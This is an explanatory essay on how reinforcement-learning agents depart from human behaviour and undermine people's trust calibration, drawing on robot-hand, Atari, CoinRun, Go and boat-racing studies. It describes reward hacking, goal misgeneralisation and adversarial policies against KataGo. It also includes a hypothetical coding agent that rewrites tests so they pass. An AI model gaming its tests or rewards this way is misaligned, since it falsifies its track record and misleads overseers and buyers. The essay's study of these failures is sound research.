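A robot arm that always succeeds but moves strangely is harder to classify. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained simulated robot hands to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. An agent trained with an RL algorithm called RLPD opened the door in 96% of trials, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without a proper grip. The researchers showed 19 people pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which was the human. Across the four tasks, the RLPD agents fooled them 24% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if agents and humans were indistinguishable.

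The hand passes the aim test because it opens the door. Whether it passes the foresight test depends on what a person needs to predict. A building manager who only cares whether the door opens can foresee everything that matters to them, so they can treat the odd movement or a jitter in the arm as a difference in style. Someone standing within reach of the arm needs to know where the hand will go next, and can't tell. The change test may matter more than either. A hand that grips and turns a lever could probably turn a round knob too, but pressing with the back of the hand would fail, and nobody could predict that failure from a 96% success rate on levers.

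These tests therefore classify an agent as human-like or alien only for a given task and a person with a particular decision to make.

### Why reward training allows such differences

Training changes a policy only in ways that affect its reward, so training does not favour the human way of doing a task over another way that earns the same reward. Suppose a cleaning robot has to cross a room to reach its charger, and an open stairwell runs along the left side of the room.

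```
stairwell |  A   A   A   G
stairwell |  A   .   .   B
stairwell |  A   .   .   B
stairwell |  S   B   B   B
```

A robot earns 10 for reaching its charger and nothing for anything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. Route A goes up beside a stairwell and then across. Route B goes across first and then up, well away from the drop. Both take six moves, so the reward arrives at $t=5$ and each route is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. A person would take route B, or at least move away from the edge early. Under this reward, however, both routes are optimal, as are the other 18 shortest routes. A policy that chooses between up and right with equal probability whenever they are equally good is also optimal, and it follows the stairwell all the way up one time in eight.

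Different training runs may produce policies that take different routes. The designers could break the tie by adding any small penalty for squares next to the stairwell, but they would have to think of it. A more realistic simulator would also break the tie. If each of the three moves along the edge carried a 1% risk of a fall that ended the run, route A would be worth only 5.73. In a simulator where wheels never slip, the agent cannot learn that moving beside a stairwell risks a fall, which people already know.

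The grid also shows that behaviour can be predictable without looking sensible. An observer who knows only that the robot takes shortest routes can predict the reckless route up the edge sooner, because three moves up leave only one possible continuation, while up, right, up leaves three.

Sometimes the human way of doing a task earns less reward, and training then selects against it. Guo and colleagues also trained agents that could choose only from short movements learned from human demonstrations. With the RLPD algorithm, this restriction cut average success over the four tasks from 68% to 52%, and success on hammering from 100% to 56%. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) used a finer-grained set of human movements and reached 61%, so much of the loss probably came from a crude set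 of movements rather than from moving like a person. With a weaker algorithm, IQL, the restriction in Guo and colleagues' experiments raised success from 14% to 39%, which suggests that human habits can be a useful starting point for an agent that would otherwise learn little.

### The central argument

The worry about deploying such agents can now be put as an argument.

1. People forecast an agent's behaviour by analogy with people.
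2. RL agents depart from that analogy.
3. The forecasts therefore fail in cases that matter.
4. The agents' internals are too hard to read to replace the analogy.
5. So people cannot calibrate their trust before deployment.

In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) gave an early warning that RL systems may surprise their users. They called explainability and user trust the most fundamental challenge for safe deployment. They did not test these claims, but researchers have since measured several parts of the argument.

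### Do people forecast by analogy?

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. The study used 414 school mathematics problems and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder, though the effect was about half as large as when they forecast a person's success. For every extra ten percentage points of people who got a problem wrong, forecasts fell by about 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

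Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. BERT, a small language model, could predict from the text which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it picked out the pair that did about 81% of the time.

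This shows that people generalise consistently, but not that they do it by thinking of a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) comes closer to showing that. It found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to go together, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary. People who are good at physics are usually good at arithmetic too, but this need not be true of a program.

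All of these experiments involved systems that answer questions or perform separate tasks. Hilpert and colleagues studied RL itself in a second study, in which 34 people watched a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm at three stages of training. Participants described the robots as having goals, remembering mistakes and reasoning about the room. The questionnaire encouraged this by asking what goals and knowledge the robot had, so the study can't show how often people would think this way unprompted. Participants' estimates of how much the robots had learned also increased faster or slower in line with the real learning curves, so thinking in human terms evidently didn't stop them from judging progress.

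### Do RL agents depart from the analogy?

Many RL agents behave in ways qualitatively different from a person's, as the Atari agents and the robot hand show, but RL does not make this inevitable. *NiceWebRL* (2025) describes a deep RL model that handled new goals much as human participants did, including their habit of reusing a familiar path when a better one was available. Its designers were trying to model human thinking, so it is hardly typical. Still, it shows that knowing an agent was trained by RL is not enough to establish a qualitative difference, and that somebody has to test the particular agent.

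### Do the forecasts fail where it matters?

A wrong forecast does harm only if people act on it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy strongly predicted whether they delegated a task to it. Their self-confidence did not predict delegation once the analysis accounted for those beliefs. Patton's experiments suggest that this last result won't hold everywhere, because self-confidence did affect the use of automation in them. In both cases, though, beliefs about the machine affected what people did.

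Vafa and colleagues calculated the consequences of such beliefs. They combined BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight language models and scored how well the two matched, giving wrong answers more weight to represent more cautious users. For someone who would use a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best of the eight, at 0.569. For someone who demanded 99% confidence, it scored worst, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. People who saw GPT-4 succeed became too sure that it would succeed elsewhere. The gap at 99% is small, the beliefs are a model's estimates rather than the choices of real users, and all eight language models are now old. Still, the result shows how a more capable system can be harder to use well, because its successes encourage people to rely on it for questions it can't answer.

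In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people chose whether to give problems to a human or to ChatGPT. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to ChatGPT, which would solve 72% of an equal mix. Participants made 60 choices and learned the result of each one before settling on a final arrangement. When the program had a name and a chatty style, 34% of participants gave it every problem, which would solve only 66%, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box".

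People kept making the mistake after 60 rounds of feedback, which supports the argument. But most participants in both groups found the right split, and a change of presentation raised the share who did from 55% to 73%, which weakens it. Designers can therefore encourage or discourage the habit of comparing these systems to people.

The same habit can make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were just as useless but would be bizarre coming from a person. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of the second.

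Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but did not find it. They showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But failures on simple diagrams lowered it by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

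One explanation is that the pattern was easy to see, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the failures came in a block. Anthis and colleagues distinguish whether a tool's limits match the user's expectations from whether the user can tell where those limits are. A strange limit may do little harm once the user has noticed it. If so, the forecasts in the argument fail mainly when an agent departs from human behaviour in ways that are both unexpected and hard to spot. Anyone who watched would then soon stop being surprised by the route along the stairwell or the grip on the door handle.

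### Do people need to read the internals?

Watching an agent may not show how it chooses its actions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found trained policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions but relied on different features of the input. They also found that groups of such policies acting together coped better with changed conditions than single policies did. A group whose members always agreed would do no better than any one of them, so these policies must have chosen different actions when conditions changed. An observer could not have told them apart by watching them in the original conditions, but could do so by examining their internals or by watching them under changed conditions.

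Acharya and colleagues tried a third approach, summarising behaviour without examining the network's internals. They recorded an agent collecting fuel on a grid while an adversary chased it, and trained a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) to predict from the starting positions whether the agent would succeed. The tree was right 87% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 66% when successes and failures were given equal weight, compared with 50% for guessing. A user could learn something from the tree about when to trust the agent, but little about the rarer outcome.

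Unreadable internals therefore prevent people from calibrating their trust in an agent only if testing before deployment does not reveal where it fails. Testing often misses failures in rare situations but usually finds them in common ones, so "cannot calibrate" is too strong as a general conclusion. People will struggle to calibrate their trust for situations that are rare, that the testers did not think of, and in which the agent does not fail as a person would. These include the unusual cases that the supervisor in the earlier worked example needed to recognise.

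### Lifts and autopilots

People rely every day on machines that do not behave like people. They can predict what a lift will do without imagining a person pulling it up, and Anthis and colleagues make the same point about calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. Any version of the argument in which trust requires human-like behaviour is therefore wrong.

A lift has a few buttons and can do only a few things, and it usually fails by stopping. An autopilot does more, and pilots spend time learning its modes and limits. Engineers specified the behaviour of both and can state its limits. A deep RL policy has no such specification. It could earn the same kind of trust if its designers restricted it to a narrow set of actions, or if testers mapped its limits well enough to teach them. Even then, people can become complacent about unfamiliar automation that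 usually works, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did.

### Human minds are opaque too

Nobody can inspect the neurons of a judge or a doctor, and both often give no reasons for their decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people to rate how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Other participants had to explain the process in detail before giving a rating, and their averages were 3.22 and 3.03. Having to explain first removed most of the extra understanding that people claimed to have of the judge. The researchers found the same pattern for recruiters and radiologists.

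This is a good reason not to demand explanations from a machine that nobody demands from a person. It weakens the claim about forecasts less, because Bonezzi and colleagues measured whether people felt they understood the judge, not whether they could predict what the judge would do. A hospital can predict a radiologist's performance fairly well without understanding radiology, because it knows how other radiologists with the same training have performed and what mistakes they tend to make when tired. It has no such population to draw on when predicting how a new policy will behave.

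### Resemblance is no proof of reliability

Making agents behave more like people could make their behaviour less unfamiliar, but it doesn't ensure that they perform well. Luqman and colleagues motivate their work partly by arguing that jerky robot motion erodes trust, yet their human-like agent succeeded less often than the unrestricted one. In Guo and colleagues' video test, how human the agents looked would not have helped anyone choose the more successful one. An agent trained purely to imitate the human demonstrations and the RLPD agent each fooled the evaluators 24% of the time, but the imitation agent succeeded in only 11% of trials on average, compared with RLPD's 68%.

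A human-like appearance may even make it harder for people to calibrate their trust in a system, because it encourages them to predict its behaviour by analogy with a person, whether or not the analogy holds. The friendly version of ChatGPT had this effect in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. Human-looking motion helps a supervisor only if the system also responds to change as a person would. Both robot-hand teams compared their agents with people on the tasks the agents had trained on, so their results don't show how the human-looking hand would handle a heavier hammer or a round doorknob.

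## Failing on easier versions of a task

Game-playing agents are easier to test on changed tasks than robot hands, because altering a game takes little work and doesn't risk breaking hardware. Easier versions of a game reveal more about how agents differ from people than harder versions do, since people also do worse at harder games. A person who can cross a busy road can cross an empty one, so anyone who predicts an agent's behaviour by analogy with a person will expect its score to hold steady or rise when the game is made easier.

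### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The agent controls the right paddle. The game controls the left one, moving it up if the ball is higher and down if it is lower, so the left paddle's height follows the ball's with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of over 99% between the two heights.

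So an agent can work out where to put its own paddle from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Both cues indicate nearly the same position throughout training, so the reward hardly favours one over the other, just as it did not favour either route past the stairwell. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on screen.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered this shortcut by building agents whose decisions they could read. The agents, called SCoBots, take a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as distances and speeds, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play, the SCoBots' performance dropped to the level of random play. Ordinary deep RL agents did just as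 badly, even though saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

The SCoBots were easy to repair. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects, and agents trained without it could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, which showed that the ball was a sufficient cue. Nobody could have told from watching the original agents win whether they were following the opponent's paddle or the ball, because both strategies produce almost the same moves.

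### Altering the Atari games

To investigate whether Pong was a special case, Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari, a tool for altering Atari games. The first release, described in *HackAtari* (2024), offered 50 variations on 16 games. By May 2025 the tool had more than 224, on over 33 games.

The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game is running. For Pong, the researchers found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever this value shows that the ball is heading towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's position with its previous position, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball. Other variations recolour objects, remove enemies or stop traffic.

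The researchers tested six standard deep RL agents: DQN, three later versions of it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. Each had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. The agents then played the variations without further training. Across 17 games and 32 variations, every type of agent scored significantly worse overall than on the original games.

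For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 15 games and one variation of each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes playing it for a score and another 15 playing the variation. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. They report 128 remaining participants in two places and 134 in another.

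People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games and fell on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The table shows some of the average scores before and after the change. In Pong and Boxing, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turned red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
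| Pong: opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Bank Heist: two banks become police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. When the cars were stopped, people got twice as many chickens across, while PPO lost three-quarters of its score and DQN, C51 and i-DQN typically scored nothing. In Space Invaders, even moving the protective shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

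Of the standard agents, IMPALA performed best on the altered games. It lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, but its average across all 15 remained above that of expert human players. It had started far ahead of them in some games and lost nothing in others, such as Freeway.

The two games on which people did worse are weak examples of easier tasks. The altered Bank Heist gives a larger reward for each robbery, but its police cars chase the player constantly. The researchers suspect that people did worse at Ms. Pac-Man because they were tired or had memorised safe routes through the old maze. Memorising routes would mean that people, too, had learned something like a shortcut.

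### What the scores leave out

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations because they expected people to cope with them and most agents failed on them. The results therefore show that such failures exist in many games, but not how often a random change would cause one. Some simplifications helped the agents a great deal. When the flying enemies in the shooting game Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106.

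Percentages can also exaggerate the difference between people and agents. The researchers measured the change in performance as

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are a player's scores on the original game and the variation, and $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of a random player. A random player scores −20.6 on both versions of Pong. By this measure, PPO got 85% worse and people got 55% better. But people still lost by 12 points on average, and PPO lost by 15. PPO had fallen from expert play to roughly the level of a beginner, while the beginners had improved slightly. With only eight or nine people per game, a small improvement like this one could be due to chance.

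The procedure also favoured people. They always played the variation last, when they had had the most practice, and they could continue learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents could not. The instructions also seem to have described what had changed, since a sample screen for Freeway includes a note that all the cars have stopped. This help probably explains part of the human improvement, but it can't explain why a change of colour eliminated PPO's entire lead in Boxing.

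A fall in score doesn't by itself prove that an agent had learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent trained on those points has little reason to learn to climb, so it has no way to score once the monkeys are gone. This failure is closer to reward hacking than to reliance on a misleading cue. The researchers traced the failure to a particular cue only in Pong, by reading a decision tree and then removing the cue.

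### Agents that start from objects

One possible remedy is to give the agent a description of the objects in the game instead of the raw picture. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, including SCoBots. As expected, colour changes barely affected them. In Boxing, one agent scored 96 before and after its boxer turned red.

Changes to the rules or layout were more damaging. All six object-based agents lost more than 85% of their score in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. SCoBots did best overall, losing about 20% across the variations and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. An object-based description therefore protects an agent from some irrelevant changes, but the agent can still learn to rely on the wrong object, like the SCoBots that followed the opponent's paddle even though they had a good description of the ball.

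### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that kept their skills in a new environment but used them to pursue something other than what their designers had rewarded. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

The main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin.

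This agent fails the aim test, because anyone who watched it in training would have inferred that it was trying to get the coin. The reward function was correct and the agent scored badly on it, whereas in reward hacking the agent scores well. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes. It may also be harder for a supervisor to notice, since the agent still looks competent.

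To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers compared two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions in the new environment. One explanation is that a system pursuing some goal produced it, and the other is that a system with fixed responses and no goal did. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns low reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

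where $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the sequence under the first explanation, averaged over a list of possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under the second. In a small grid world, one policy walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the figure was 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments.

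Even in CoinRun, it is hard to say whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates how good each situation is gave the highest value to standing at the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's aim from those estimates would have expected it to stop there.

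Sometimes there is no right choice, because the training leaves the goal ambiguous. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, but nothing in its training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way.

### Weak opponents that beat strong Go programs

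Most of the altered games were new to the agents in an obvious way, but a Go program can fail even when the rules and the board stay the same. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trained mainly through self-play (playing against copies of itself) and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to defeat it. These opponents do not play Go well. Amateurs can easily beat one of them, yet it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It wins because KataGo misjudges the safety of certain ring-shaped groups of stones.

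Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited this weakness. Years of excellent results hadn't revealed it, because normal play rarely leads to such positions. This is consistent with AlphaGo's skill in positions it had never seen, because a program can handle nearly all unfamiliar positions well and still fail badly in a few.

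The weakness was also hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had adopted one of them in December 2022, by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the dangerous shapes. Later versions defended well against the original opponent. But a newly trained opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by exploiting an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. Another used ring-shaped groups again and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

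For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained the program to beat the latest opponent and then trained the opponent to beat the improved program. The final program could beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of its games against it. When the program searched more deeply, that opponent won only 4% of its games, but the opponent from the ninth round won 42% even against a much deeper search.

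The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The resulting program played at the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an opponent trained against it. The researchers therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to defend against strategies that neither side would choose.

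The defences made attacks harder, and the researchers could query the program without limit while training opponents against it. An ordinary user is unlikely to find such a weakness by accident. How much it matters in other systems depends partly on whether anyone would gain from making them fail, which is more likely in financial trading than in cooling a building. People can correct the mistake more easily than the program can. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can learn to defend against the ring-shaped groups from a simple explanation, whereas the program kept losing to new variants even after training on many examples.

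### What people already know

One objection to all these comparisons is that they may show only that people started with more knowledge. People bring a lifetime of learning to a game, while most of the agents were trained only on that game. Someone playing Freeway for the first time already knows what a road is and why stationary cars are less dangerous than moving ones.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, then made versions that looked different but had the same underlying structure. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal. People took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original, 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, and 7.7 minutes when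 similar blocks everywhere also hid which places were worth exploring. When the researchers masked all these visual clues, people took 20 minutes and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. So many gave up on this version that the researchers had to raise the pay.

An RL agent needed about as many actions as in the unaltered game when researchers disguised the objects, hid where they were, or disguised the platforms and ladders. It needed nearly twice as many only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. The agent played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it, and the averages include only the training runs that succeeded. It also learned far more slowly than people, taking around four million actions in a simple game that they finished in about 3,000.

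The objection is therefore right that people adapt to stationary cars because they already know about cars. They can do very badly when a game keeps them from using what they know. Their knowledge can even lower their scores. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, people assumed the aim was to reach a princess and went straight to her, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

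People bring prior knowledge to these tasks that the agent lacks, so the experiments are a poor basis for ranking people and algorithms by intelligence, as the title of Blüml and colleagues' paper does. This objection doesn't help a supervisor, however, who will use the same knowledge to guess which changes are harmless. The guess goes wrong because the agent lacks that knowledge. The objection also explains less about Go, where KataGo had far more experience of the game than any of the amateurs who could spot its mistakes.

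### Varied training and pretrained models

If the agent fails because its training was too narrow, more varied training should help, and in CoinRun it did. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. So few levels can matter because, when the coin is always at the end, "run right" and "fetch the coin" both earn 10 per level, and the reward favours neither. Suppose that running right misses 60% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of levels have such coins, running right earns an average of 10 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.6) = 9.88, while fetching the coin still earns 10. The difference is only 0.12, but it consistently favours fetching the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports similarly that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to fetch them wherever they were.

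Varied training helps only if it breaks the link between the misleading cue and the reward. The original CoinRun agent trained on levels with different obstacles and layouts, but the coin never moved. Even moving the target may not be enough. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within one corner, and the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until that region was quite large. Designers also have to know which cue to vary. Few people would have thought of the opponent's paddle in Pong. In Go, nine rounds of training against deliberately varied opponents did not cover every variant of a known weakness.

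Another approach is to let the agent keep learning after the task changes. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent using a method called ACE continued training in levels where the coin had moved. It learned to go for the coin without receiving any reward information there. A deployed system that kept learning this way would again have the problem that its current policy is no longer the one that passed the tests.

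Large pretrained models might narrow the gap more directly, because they have already learned from text and images much of what Dubey and colleagues hid from their players, such as what ladders and keys are for. Blüml and colleagues did not test any pretrained models, so their agents' failures may not carry over to them. But general knowledge does not guarantee steady performance, since the language-model agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were unreliable. Those tests did not compare the agents with people, so they don't show whether a pretrained model would handle an easier version of a task as well as a person does.

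## Earning reward in ways the designers did not intend

An agent can also fail to do what its designers intended when its task has not changed. In reward hacking, the score is flawed, so an agent can score well while defeating the designers' purpose. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, did not score well when it ran past the coin.

Earning reward in unintended ways can make a system's track record misleading, since the record usually consists of the same scores that training rewards. Suppose two versions of a coding agent attempt 100 tasks, and automatic tests decide which attempts count as successes. Version A solves 85 tasks and fails 15. Version B solves 80, and on 10 of the other 20 it rewrites the tests so that they pass. The record shows 85% for A and 90% for B, so a buyer relying on it would choose the worse agent, and training that rewards passing tests would push A towards B's behaviour.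 Running more tasks would make B's score more precise but would not correct it. The buyer needs a second measure that was not used in training, such as a person's review of a sample of the code.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress anyway. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

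Some invented figures show how circling in the lagoon can be the best policy. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, and the boat hits 25 targets in the 100 seconds it takes to finish the course, for a score of 2,500. In the lagoon, the boat hits three targets in each ten-second circle, and they reappear in time for the next one. In 100 seconds it completes ten circles and scores 10 × 3 × 100 = 3,000, which is 20% more.

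The obvious fix is a bonus for finishing, which here would need to exceed 500 points. If a boat that hasn't finished could continue for 200 seconds, circling would earn 6,000 points and the bonus would need to exceed 3,500. To set the bonus high enough, the designers would have to know how long the agent could keep circling, which is hard to guess before anyone has seen it do so.

DeepMind (2020) used the same boat to make a more general point about rewards for steps along the way. They can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In that scheme, designers give every position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

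$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards along any path add up to $\Phi$ at the last position minus $\Phi$ at the first, so a full circle adds nothing. If $\Phi$ were the distance covered along the course, the boat would gain reward by going forward and lose the same amount by going back.

The boat fails the aim test, since a person told that the agent was playing a racing game would have expected it to race. OpenAI expected the vast majority of people to try to finish the course. But someone who cared only about the score might well have chosen the lagoon too. The agent differs from most players in that it had no goal besides the score.

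Designers can't count on finding a score that is safe from this. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, treats a score as hackable if some change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and lowers what the designers really want:

$$J_{\text{score}}(\pi') > J_{\text{score}}(\pi) \quad \text{while} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

The paper shows that if an agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, and two non-constant reward functions rank policies differently, then some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. This proves that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Restricting the agent to a limited set of policies can remove the problem, which is another reason businesses allow their deployed agents only a narrow set of actions.

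### Games built to mislead

Some strange behaviour doesn't help an agent score. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested an RL algorithm called A2C on four games in which easy early rewards lead away from the best policy. They compared it with six planning programs, which can simulate the results of their moves before acting. The planners had only 40 milliseconds per move, so they couldn't look far ahead. A2C couldn't simulate its moves and relied on what it had learned over five million frames of training.

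In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a path with a nearby coin and a path with more coins farther away, and can't turn back. In Flower, seeds are worth nothing when they sprout and up to ten points when fully grown. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point, and the tenth kills the player and costs 20 points. In Invest, the player can hand points to three bankers and get more back later.

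| Game | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Flower | 229 | 605 | 7 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |
| Invest | 70 | 190 | 1 |

The mints hurt A2C more than they hurt any of the planners. A planner can simulate its next move and find that the tenth mint is fatal, while A2C had to learn that mints are good nine times and fatal the tenth. It had not finished learning this game when training stopped, so more training might have helped. In Flower, A2C got worse with training. At first it was slow to reach the flowers, so they had time to grow. As it got faster, its score fell because it collected them younger. Some planners did better in this game, but Bontrager and colleagues suspect that this was only because they were bad at collecting flowers.

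A2C's behaviour in Invest was the strangest. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. Green therefore yields one point of profit every 15 steps, and red yields one every 7.5. In all five training runs, A2C invested only with green. After each investment it ran to a far corner of the board, waited there for the points, and ran back to invest again. The corner varied between runs and has no effect on the payout, and the trip delays the next investment. But the walk took about as long as the banker did, so reaching the corner had always coincided with the reward.

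The researchers compare this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed odd, repetitive movements when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did. A2C still beat five of the six planners at Invest, because it had learned to accept a loss now for a gain later.

The score measured what the designers wanted, and A2C earned less of it than it could have, so none of this is reward hacking. It still makes a supervisor's job harder, because someone who sees an agent run to a corner can't tell whether it has discovered something useful, as AlphaGo had with move 37, or is repeating an accident of its training. The evidence comes from a single older algorithm in games designed to trick it, so it shows that such habits can form but not how common they are.

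### Cheating on coding tasks

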